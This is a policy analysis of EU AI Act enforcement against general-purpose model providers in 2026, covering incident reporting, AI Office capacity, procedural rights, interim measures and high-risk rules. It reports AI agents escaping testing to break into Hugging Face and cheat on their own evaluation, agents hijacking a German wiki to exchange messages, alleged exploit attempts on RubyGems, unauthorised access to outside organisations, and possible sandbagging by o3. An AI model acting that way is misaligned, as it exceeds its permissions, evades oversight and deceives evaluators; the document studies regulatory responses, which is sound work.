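The first real test of these duties came in July 2026, when Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It revoked the affected credentials and informed law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At first it did not know which model was behind the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that models it had been testing were responsible (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The agents had carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. *EU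 AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and cheat on their own evaluation.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI did inform the AI Office. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. His criticism and his call for the AI Office to use its powers more actively appear in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both accounts can be true, since a company can publish a post before its report reaches the regulator or at about the same time. If Benifei is right about the order of events, the reporting duty added little to the public announcement in this case.

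Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting duty. Bastians and Herbosch think that OpenAI had to report it, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, which supports Bastians and Herbosch's reading. A company can hardly claim that it was testing this model "before" placing it on the market, although it might argue that it tested a different version. Küsters's reading would be much stronger if the only model to escape had been unreleased. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for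 planned trials of a system, not for an escape from a laboratory.

Article 55, however, covers systemic risks that arise from developing a model, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. The Commission can therefore reasonably argue that a provider's duties extend to its test environment, at least when the provider already has related models on the market. It would be safer to state this explicitly in the Act. A model is often most capable and least restricted while the company is still testing it, so an exemption for testing would exclude some of the most dangerous periods.

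### Incidents that may not be "serious"

Two further incidents exposed a different weakness. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He called such reports "not just a tick-box" but would not say when the Commission had received this one.

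In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the law required OpenAI to file the report. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which are largely the harms for which the Code sets reporting deadlines, such as a death or serious damage to property. A wiki full of messages between agents is not obviously one of them. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells compliance training, suggests that the Code may have made reporting easier anyway by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

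In the other case, OpenAI filed no report. Independent security researchers revealed in September that its agents had targeted the online software registry RubyGems in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

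Euractiv suspects that OpenAI interprets "serious incident" narrowly, partly on the claim that the company had not reported the wiki either. But Regnier had confirmed eleven days earlier that it had, and an official confirmation is better evidence. If OpenAI did report the wiki, its decision not to report RubyGems is harder to explain by severity alone, because an attempt to exploit a security flaw sounds worse than chatter on an abandoned website. The company may not have believed that the attempt took place.

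The Commission would have a weak case for a fine here. It would have to establish what the agents did in May, show that the consequences were serious enough to fall under the Act, and then show that OpenAI was at least negligent in not reporting them. The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so a signatory may have promised to report something that the Act's definition does not clearly cover. This helps the Commission only a little, because breaking that promise would damage trust, but a fine would still depend on the Act.

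The definition also has a structural flaw because it depends on harm that has already happened, while reports are useful largely for the harm they may help prevent. An agent that tries to break into a registry and fails reveals almost as much about the model as one that succeeds. The final Code could have covered such cases if the drafters had kept the separate duty to report near misses.

### Many questions, no fines

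Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July. The Commission gained the power to compel answers two days later and sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The AI Office called each one a "simple request for information", which Mätzler considers an understatement.

Virkkunen explained the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they keep people, or the AI itself, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after its public release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact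 with them. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

The safety questions concern the parts of the Code where companies have the most freedom. This is a sensible way to begin, because the AI Office cannot judge whether a company's monitoring is appropriate until it knows what the company does. Answers from several companies will also show it what the better ones consider normal. A company far below that level would then find it harder to defend its own criteria as state of the art.

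The inquiry into the summer's incidents became public in October. It concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies have signed the whole Code, so signing evidently does not spare a company formal questions.

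On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on whether people can still monitor the newest models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

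By early December 2026, no formal model evaluation, binding measure or fine under these powers had become public, but four months is too short to conclude much from this. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, whose duties for the largest online platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. Christoph thinks these cases still led platforms that had treated the law as a formality to take it more seriously.

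With the platforms, the Commission soon moved from questions to formal proceedings and preliminary findings, but it has not yet done so over the Hugging Face break-in. If it is still only asking questions a year after the break-in, companies will have good reason to doubt that it intends to go further.

### How much can 36 people check?

The Commission had a larger staff for the platform law, many of whom had years of experience in competition cases. Stan puts the unit that evaluates general-purpose models at 36 people on the eve of enforcement. The figure varies slightly by source and date. The official who spoke to Soares in July counted 38. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that Virkkunen told Parliament more than 40 people worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds.

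A rough calculation indicates how many models such a unit can test in a year. If testing a model for one risk occupies three people for 20 working days, the period the Code describes as appropriate, testing for the four named risks takes 240 person-days. With 220 working days a year each, 36 people have 7,920 days between them, enough to test 33 models if they do nothing else, or about eight if testing takes up a quarter of their time. They also have to read model reports, follow up incidents, evaluate the answers to their requests and help build cases that will stand up in court.

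Eight thorough evaluations a year would not be negligible, given that the drafters of the safety chapter expected only 5 to 15 providers. The AI Office doesn't have to test every model, and it can bring in outside experts. But several companies now release new models every few months, and each could argue that findings about an earlier model no longer apply. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a Swiss policy organisation, that recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He adds that the AI Office's new responsibility for AI systems built on a provider's own models will stretch the office further. The Commission has proposed 38 extra posts, which would help, but even if all of them went to the unit, it would still be far short of 160 staff.

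Funding for posts may not be enough, because Christoph also finds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The AI Office competes for them with the companies it supervises. It has at least appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation, Professor Abate, who the European Commission says specialises in the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems.

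### Relying on what companies declare

How much of this checking is necessary depends on how far companies' own assessments can be trusted. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories, who include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, such as those on computing power and evaluation results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

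The incidents of 2026 give the letter some support. When the European DIGITAL SME Alliance commented on the Hugging Face break-in, almost everything known about it came from the company responsible. The AI Office later found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, though this does not show that either company had assessed its risks wrongly.

Even a company that declares everything honestly can correctly conclude that a risk is low by using a method that would have given the same result if the risk had been high. A regulator who checks only whether the conclusion follows from the company's criteria would miss this flaw.

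The AI Office has the legal power to obtain the evidence behind a company's conclusion. It also needs people with the time and expertise to read that evidence critically.

### Unclear rules and scarce staff

More staff would not solve the problem with Article 2(8). If the exemption for testing covers an escape from a laboratory, 160 officials would have no more authority to demand a report than 36. The Commission can publish its interpretation, but only the courts or an amendment can settle the matter. The definition of a serious incident raises much the same problem. The Commission could use examples in guidance to clarify whether a failed attack counts, as long as the guidance stays within the Act's wording.

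Neither remedy fully addresses the difficulty of detecting incidents like the RubyGems case. The alleged attack took place in May, and the public heard of it in September from independent researchers. A larger AI Office would probably have missed it too, since the best evidence is in the company's and the registry's logs. The new channels that Mätzler and 高 describe may be more useful than extra officials. The AI Office now accepts complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on a provider's models, and confidential tips from whistleblowers.

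The training-data summaries show that a clear rule makes violations easier to spot but doesn't guarantee compliance. The official template for them leaves far less room for interpretation than the requirement for "adequate" mitigation, yet according to Euractiv, many companies published only sketchy information or none at all. Because anybody can check whether a summary is missing, the AI Office could write to the companies concerned within weeks of gaining its powers.

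To act against the provider with the 93% filter, officials would have to obtain the test results, work out the effect of repeated attempts, find out what comparable companies achieve and prepare for the provider's experts to dispute every step. Each open term in the safety duties adds work of this kind, so wording that a well-staffed regulator could manage can be close to unenforceable for a small one. Until the AI Office grows, the easiest improvement may be to make companies state their thresholds in comparable terms, such as the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. This would make a weak threshold almost as easy to spot as a missing form.

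## What protections do companies have, and do they slow safety action?

After spotting a weak threshold, the Commission must still show that the company broke the law or that its model is dangerous, and the company has a right to respond. Industry groups consider the company's rights too weak for penalties that can exceed a billion euros, while safety groups want the Commission to act faster and investigate more thoroughly. These demands conflict less than they seem to, because the procedure for fining a company is largely separate from the Commission's powers to deal with a dangerous model.

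### From a question to a recall

Most cases will probably begin with a request for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask for the documents a provider must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete.

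Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. It can do this to check compliance if the information it received was insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, and in that case the Act doesn't require it to request documents first. CCIA Europe (2026) wanted the Commission to treat access to a model as a last resort, which suits compliance checks better than investigations of a possible danger.

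The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request a provider to:

- comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which covers authorised representatives;
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

On paper, the Commission could recall a model more easily than it could make the provider improve a filter. Its power to demand compliance doesn't mention the safety duties of Article 55, and it can order better safeguards only after an evaluation, whereas a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Proportionality should prevent the Commission from recalling a model if a better filter would remove the danger equally well, since the recall would then be unnecessary. At a September briefing, a Commission spokesman likewise spoke of recalls only "in extreme cases"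 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Before any of these steps, the AI Office may invite the provider to a structured dialogue. BSA wanted to make the dialogue compulsory before any demand for access, but it remains optional. If the dialogue concerns required measures, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This could be the quickest route, because nobody has to prove a breach. But Article 101 doesn't list a broken commitment among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission might have to formally request the same measures before it could fine the company for ignoring them.

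The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for fining a company that acted intentionally or negligently: breaking the Act's rules for models, failing to answer a request for information or answering it misleadingly, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine on any of these grounds is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, although some commentary gives a lower maximum for failures to supply information. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the fine for a misleading answer could reach €1.2 billion.

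The €15 million maximum fine applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, it would be three-quarters of a year's revenue. The Commission could rarely justify such a fine, because it must consider proportionality, how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted.

### The rights in the Act itself

The Act contains few procedural rights written specifically for model providers. In a single sentence, *Article 94* (Prighter) applies to them Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, with whatever adjustments models require. The Act's preamble (Springlex edition) calls this a safeguard "where needed" beyond the Act's own procedural rights.

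Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to appeal. Before acting, it must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act at once, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

Article 101 gives a company facing a fine two further protections. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond before deciding. The Court of Justice then has unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, so judges can replace the Commission's figure with their own, which may be higher.

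A decision to withdraw a model doesn't get this full review. Judges would check it for legal errors, but the bond-buying cases showed that they allow an institution considerable discretion on complex technical questions. Losing the EU market could cost a company far more than a fine of 3% of its turnover, so courts may well review the smaller loss more closely.

### What the 2026 procedural regulation adds

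The Act left the details of evaluations and fines to the Commission. In *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned a single set of rules "drawing on precedents". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers.

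PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the March draft at length. The European Commission's final text differs from that draft in several places, mostly in the companies' favour.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Length of the answer | Up to 50 pages | Up to 50 pages |
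| Access to the model | No stated link to the purpose of the evaluation | Must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" them | Provider may have to disable them |
| Independent experts | No formal way to object | Provider may submit reasoned observations |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Phrase deleted, but the list of grounds is still open-ended |
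| Interim measures | Available before proceedings open | Unchanged |

CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, and up to two months in complex cases. Three weeks is short for a company that must explain how it trained and tested a model, although the Commission can extend the deadline if the company gives good reasons before it expires. The 50-page limit is less of a problem than it sounds, because at up to 4,700 characters per page it allows 235,000 characters, or very roughly 38,000 words, and annexes that only contain evidence don't count. CCIA Europe also wanted the Commission to be able to waive the limit, but the regulation doesn't provide for that.

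A company can't see the Commission's file until it has received the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents cited in those findings, with other companies' business secrets removed. Only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file without redactions, and they can't pass it on to the company. In exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold documents even from them.

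This would matter to the provider with the 93% filter, because the Commission would probably show that the filter falls short of the state of the art by comparing it with competitors' filters, whose test results are confidential. Outside experts could check those results, but the engineers who built the filter could not. CCIA Europe had the opposite worry, that outsiders would see too much source code and too many trade secrets. One of its members could be the accused company in one case and the competitor with secrets in the next, so access through outside advisers seems a fair compromise, as long as the accused company can find advisers who understand the technology.

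The right of access also excludes the scientific panel's internal documents. In the microscope case, the Court objected that the university had no chance to present its arguments to the Commission's experts. A fine that depended heavily on the panel's advice would be open to a similar objection if the company never saw that advice. The regulation lets the Commission disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement, and it would be wise to disclose the advice in such a case.

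Customers who complain about a provider also have reason to worry about the file, because a company that builds products on the provider's model may lose access or pay more if the provider finds out who complained. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to treat complainants' identities as confidential by default in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. The final text protects "other confidential information" but doesn't mention complainants' names.

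### Who evaluates, and how long the Commission has

When the Commission appoints outside evaluators, it must consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object that an evaluator doesn't meet the Act's criteria, but the Commission may dismiss the evaluator only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves this. That standard is hard for a company to meet if it knows about an evaluator's ties to a competitor but has no documents to prove them.

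Uuk also considered the draft's independence rules too weak. The EU's medicines agency checks experts' interests over the previous three years, and its food safety agency checks the previous five. But Uuk proposed letting evaluators come directly from AI companies until August 2028, because so few people are qualified. The final text requires declarations of interest, as Uuk had asked, but no waiting period before an evaluator takes a job with a provider.

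The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and five years from the final decision to collect it. Any investigative step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period for imposing the fine, up to a limit of ten years in total. Suppose a company stops breaking the rules on 1 September 2026 and the Commission sends it a question on 1 March 2030. The Commission then has until 1 March 2035, and further questions could extend this to 1 September 2036 at the latest, unless a court case pauses the period.

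CCIA Europe wanted each step to pause the fining clock instead of restarting it, whereas Uuk considered the periods appropriate and consistent with competition law and the Digital Services Act. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October draft with the same ten-year limit for the AI systems that the Commission supervises directly. With a limit that long, a company may have to keep test records for models it retired long ago. The rule doesn't slow the Commission, but it removes some of the pressure to act quickly.

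### Access to weights, with the logs off

During an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to source code, the hosting infrastructure and the model's weights (its trained parameters). It can also demand every level of access the provider's own employees have.

BSA wanted to remove third-party access to weights. It argued that companies have to guard their weights closely and that anyone who obtains them can retrain the model for other purposes. It also feared that governments with weaker security would demand the same access. The Code of Practice doesn't require signatories to give weights to outside evaluators. Uuk in effect replied to BSA with the example of METR, which could not rule out that OpenAI's o3 model had deliberately underperformed in its tests and had only limited access to information it needed to interpret the results.

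Whether access meets the necessity condition depends on the evaluation. An evaluator can find out through an ordinary interface whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, but may need to look inside the model to find out whether it is hiding an ability. The final text allows for this difference by requiring that access suit the purpose of the evaluation. It also doesn't require the provider to hand over a copy of the model, so evaluators could examine the weights on the provider's own secure machines.

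Switching off the logs is harder to justify. BSA objected that a provider could no longer check whether the Commission had used its access only for the evaluation. CCIA Europe argued that disabling logs conflicts with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. Uuk supported the requirement to disable them because a provider that watches the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them.

That is a real risk, but after the break-in at Hugging Face, it would be reckless to run a highly capable agent with nobody recording what it does. The Commission can have logs disabled only "to the extent necessary" for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. In many cases it would be enough to keep the logs but prevent the provider from reading them until the tests are over.

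### Stopping a model before a case opens

Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

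Competition law and the Digital Services Act contain similar powers, but with limits that Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation lacks. Under competition law, the damage must be irreparable as well as serious. Both laws limit an interim order to a specified period, and under the Digital Services Act the Commission can make one only in the context of proceedings.

A 2026 competition case suggests that the Commission can act urgently and still consider a company's arguments. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission ordered Meta to restore AI assistants' earlier access to WhatsApp for up to three years while the investigation continued. It found a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and it rejected Meta's arguments one by one, including the claim that technical pressures justified excluding the assistants.

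CCIA Europe objected that Article 5(3) doesn't give providers the right to be heard. The omission is less serious than it looks, because the right in Article 18 comes from the Act itself and an implementing regulation cannot remove it. The Commission should therefore hear the provider before acting if there is time, and soon afterwards if there isn't. CCIA Europe also wanted the Commission to produce evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk.

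Uuk strongly supported the emergency power but found it too narrow, and asked the Commission to confirm that it covers models already on the market and to make it available after proceedings have begun. The final text does neither. It makes little sense for the Commission to lose this power once it opens a case, although it would still have its Article 93 powers.

### Do Articles 92(6) and 101(6) go that far?

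An implementing regulation can work out the details of a law but can't add new powers to it. The Commission bases the procedural regulation on Article 92(6) of the Act, which covers the arrangements and conditions for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which covers "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine.

BSA thinks the rules on weights and logs go beyond Article 92, while Uuk thinks the list of access methods clarifies what the Act already allows. Uuk has the better argument on weights, since Article 92(3) lets the Commission use "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act doesn't mention logs, but a rule that keeps an evaluation confidential is plausibly one of the evaluation's "conditions".

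The legal basis for interim measures is much weaker. CCIA Europe argues that the AI Act and the law on product checks allow interim measures only for AI systems, and that the Commission should have deleted Article 5(3). Uuk calls the power indispensable and in line with the precautionary principle, but that principle guides how an authority uses its powers and doesn't give it new ones. In its recitals, the Commission doesn't explain interim measures and states only that it can investigate and "request measures" before opening proceedings. A committee of member states supported the regulation, which shows political agreement but doesn't settle the legal question.

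CCIA Europe is probably right on the wording, because keeping a model off the market is not an arrangement for evaluating it and is hardly a procedural safeguard for a company facing a fine. The 2026 amending regulation strengthens the objection. Rijo reports that legislators wrote inspections, binding commitments, periodic penalty payments and rights of defence into the Act itself for AI systems under the Commission's direct supervision. They did not amend the articles on models to include a power to order interim measures.

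The Commission's best reply is *Camera Care* (1980), a competition case. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures, although the regulation then in force did not mention them, because it needed them to exercise its power to end infringements effectively. The Commission could argue that its Article 93 power to restrict or withdraw a model similarly implies a power to do so provisionally. However, the Court required the measures to be urgent and temporary, and the company to keep its essential procedural rights.

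If the power comes from Article 93, the Commission would do better to cite that article directly. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, but it doesn't mention interim measures under the procedural regulation. A company that defied an order based only on Article 5(3) of that regulation could argue that the defiance itself carried no penalty.

Periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company complies, raise the same problem. Article 101 mentions them when it explains how to set a fine, and the procedural regulation sets time limits for them, but neither text lets the Commission impose them on model providers. Citing the explicit rules on these payments in the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, Uuk asked the Commission to fill this gap in the procedural regulation, but only legislators can create a new penalty.

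### Investigator and judge

The Commission investigates the company, decides whether it broke the law and sets the fine, as it does under competition law and the Digital Services Act. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a fine from Italy's competition authority because courts with full jurisdiction could review it. The Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about the Commission's own competition fines in *Chalkor* the same year. The Court added that judges can't cite the Commission's discretion as a reason to skip a thorough review of the facts.

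Article 101 provides for this full review, so a challenge to the basic design of the fining procedure would probably fail. That reasoning doesn't cover an order to withdraw a model.

BSA's complaint that there is no oral hearing is more practical. The Commission says it left the hearing out to balance efficiency against the right to be heard. It can cite the Digital Services Act as a precedent, since the procedure there also relies on written observations.

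That reason is weak for fines. Disputes about model testing are technical, and an hour of questions might reveal a misunderstanding that remained after 50 written pages. A hearing would take a day or two in a case that lasts more than a year.

According to PPC Land, a business association called AI & Partners objected that a company can't contest the terms of access to its model before it has to comply. The association thinks this may conflict with the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter. The company can go to court, but a lawsuit doesn't suspend the demand for access unless the judges order it, and refusing access risks a fine. If every lawsuit suspended the demand automatically, a provider could delay an evaluation for months while the model stayed on the market. This is one of the few places where a stronger right for companies would clearly reduce safety.

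### Questions that may incriminate the company

A provider must answer the Commission's questions truthfully, even when the answers help to prove an infringement, and can be fined if it doesn't. EU law limits this duty. In *Orkem* (1989), another competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can compel a company to supply facts and existing documents, even incriminating ones, but can't force it to give answers that would amount to admitting the infringement.

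No court has applied *Orkem* to the AI Act, but its distinction between facts and admissions would work for most questions. The Commission could ask the provider with the 93% filter for its test results and the date it learned that attackers could simply try again, but could not make the provider admit that it had negligently ignored the danger.

A question about why the provider considered the risk acceptable is harder to classify. An honest answer might reveal negligence, but a signatory of the Code already has to give its reasons in the model report, before anyone suspects a breach, and the Commission can ask for existing documents. A right to withhold all such reasoning would defeat much of Article 55, because hardly anybody outside the company knows how it judged the risk.

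A provider that expects the Commission to use every incident report as evidence against it will interpret "serious incident" as narrowly as it can. The Code's statement that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps a little, but it doesn't stop the Commission from using the facts in the report.

### An urgent danger

Suppose outside researchers show the AI Office that a model on the EU market can break into hospital networks, and the provider disputes their evidence. If the Commission takes the full route to an order for better safeguards, the timeline might look like this:

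| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Request for information and answer | 7 |
| Consulting the AI Board and arranging access | 7 |
| Evaluation lasting 20 working days, as in the Code | 28 |
| Hearing the provider, with the usual minimum of 10 working days | 14 |
| Writing and adopting the decision | 4 |
| Total | 60 |

These figures are assumptions, except for the minimum for the hearing. The hearing accounts for just under a quarter of the time. Shortening the evaluation to one week would save the Commission three weeks, more than skipping the provider's hearing would.

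The Commission can also act faster by restricting the model under Article 93 without an evaluation. If the danger is urgent enough, it can act first under Article 18 and hear the provider afterwards. With convincing evidence from the researchers, it could decide within days. It would spend most of that time checking the evidence, and the provider's rights would not delay the decision.

If the Commission skipped the hearing entirely, it could overlook an obvious explanation, and a court could suspend or annul its decision as a result. The model would then return to the market and the Commission would have to start again. Giving the provider 48 hours to point out errors would reduce that risk with little delay. It might also persuade the provider to restrict the model voluntarily, which it can do within hours if the model runs on its own servers.

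The Act's limits could cause more delay than the provider's rights. An interim measure requires a prima facie infringement. If the model in the example had escaped from testing before its release, doubts about the Act's reach, which Euronews also reports, could leave the Commission arguing about its powers while the danger continued. Older models present a similar problem until their transition period ends in August 2027. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises companies to work out which of their models the AI Office can already act against.

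### An ordinary fine

Suppose the Commission wants to fine the provider with the 93% filter. It might need a year to collect the test results, compare them with other companies' and write its preliminary findings. The provider's advisers then spend six weeks on the file, and the provider is given six weeks instead of three to answer. The Commission takes three months to consider the answer and decide. The procedure lasts about 18 months, and the rights to see the file and respond account for nearly three of them. If the provider goes to court, the case could easily last several more years.

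Even with these protections, the Commission can require a better filter long before it decides on a fine if an evaluation raises serious concern. The procedural regulation allows it to use its other powers before it opens proceedings, and nothing in Article 93 prevents it from requesting measures during them.

A late fine deters less, because by the time the courts have finished, the provider may have replaced the model several times and earned far more from it than the amount of the fine. But the company's right to respond causes only a small part of that delay. If the Commission had granted the four-week minimum that CCIA Europe requested, a case that needed no extension would have taken one week longer.

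## How do these duties compare with those for high-risk systems?

Regulators can already open such a case against a model provider, but they can't use the Act's high-risk rules against a company that sells carelessly built hiring software until December 2027, because the 2026 amending regulation postponed those rules.

Legislators based the high-risk rules on what people use AI for. Article 6, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers two groups of systems. The first contains regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and their safety components. The second contains systems for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and border control. A simple program that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while a far more capable chatbot that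 helps people write poems is not. A provider can argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people.

| | High-risk systems | Systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Check before sale | Conformity assessment, which the provider does itself for most listed uses | None in the Act; signatories of the Code must complete a full assessment |
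| Requirements | Seven articles on topics such as data, logs and human oversight, plus quality management | Four short duties in Article 55, on top of Article 53 |
| Harmonised standards | Give a presumption of conformity, but are late | Would give the same presumption; the Code fills the gap |
| Enforcer | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | The Commission, through the AI Office |
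| Maximum fine for most breaches | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | The same |
| Maximum for smaller companies | Whichever of the two is lower | No special limit |
| Products already on the market | Exempt until their design changes significantly, with a 2030 deadline for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Enforceable from | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2026 |

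In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ebers argues that a separate category for general-purpose models is inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. The objection has some merit for Article 53, which requires providers to document harmless models as well as dangerous ones. It is weaker for Article 55, because a list of purposes would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

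### The check before sale

The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for customers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They name many more topics than Article 55 does, but their wording is similarly open. For example, human oversight must be "commensurate with the risks".

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets these requirements, a process called conformity assessment. Some assessments are carried out by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. But under the European Commission's *Article 43*, hiring tools and most other listed systems go through "internal control", which, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". The provider reviews its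 own documentation and quality management, signs a declaration, puts the CE marking on the product and enters the product in an EU database. Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider follows harmonised standards in full, and regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law.

People who want "checks before sale" for frontier models often have something stricter in mind than the high-risk rules. A signatory of the Code must normally have outsiders test its model before release, whereas the maker of a hiring tool can sell it without any outside review. The hiring rules are stronger in another way, because they are law and apply to every provider, including those that would not have signed a code.

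### How much risk may remain

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It must first design out the risks it can, then add controls for those it can't eliminate, and finally give customers the information and training they need to handle the rest.

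The risk that remains, called the residual risk, must be low enough that it "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who judges this. In practice, the provider decides first, and an authority may disagree later. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, so it can't choose a pass mark to fit the results.

In *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) interprets Article 9 using the safety-engineering standard that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). On this reading, a company must keep reducing the risk until the burden of the next step would grossly outweigh its benefit. Because the Act also refers to the state of the art, the acceptable residual risk shrinks as better techniques become available.

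Suppose a hiring tool processes 10,000 qualified applicants a year who have taken a career break, and wrongly rejects 6% of them. Better training data would cost €30,000 and halve the error rate, sparing 300 people a year. A custom-built model would cost another €3 million and lower the rate from 3% to 2.9%, sparing ten more. Under ALARP, the provider must buy the better data but probably not the custom model.

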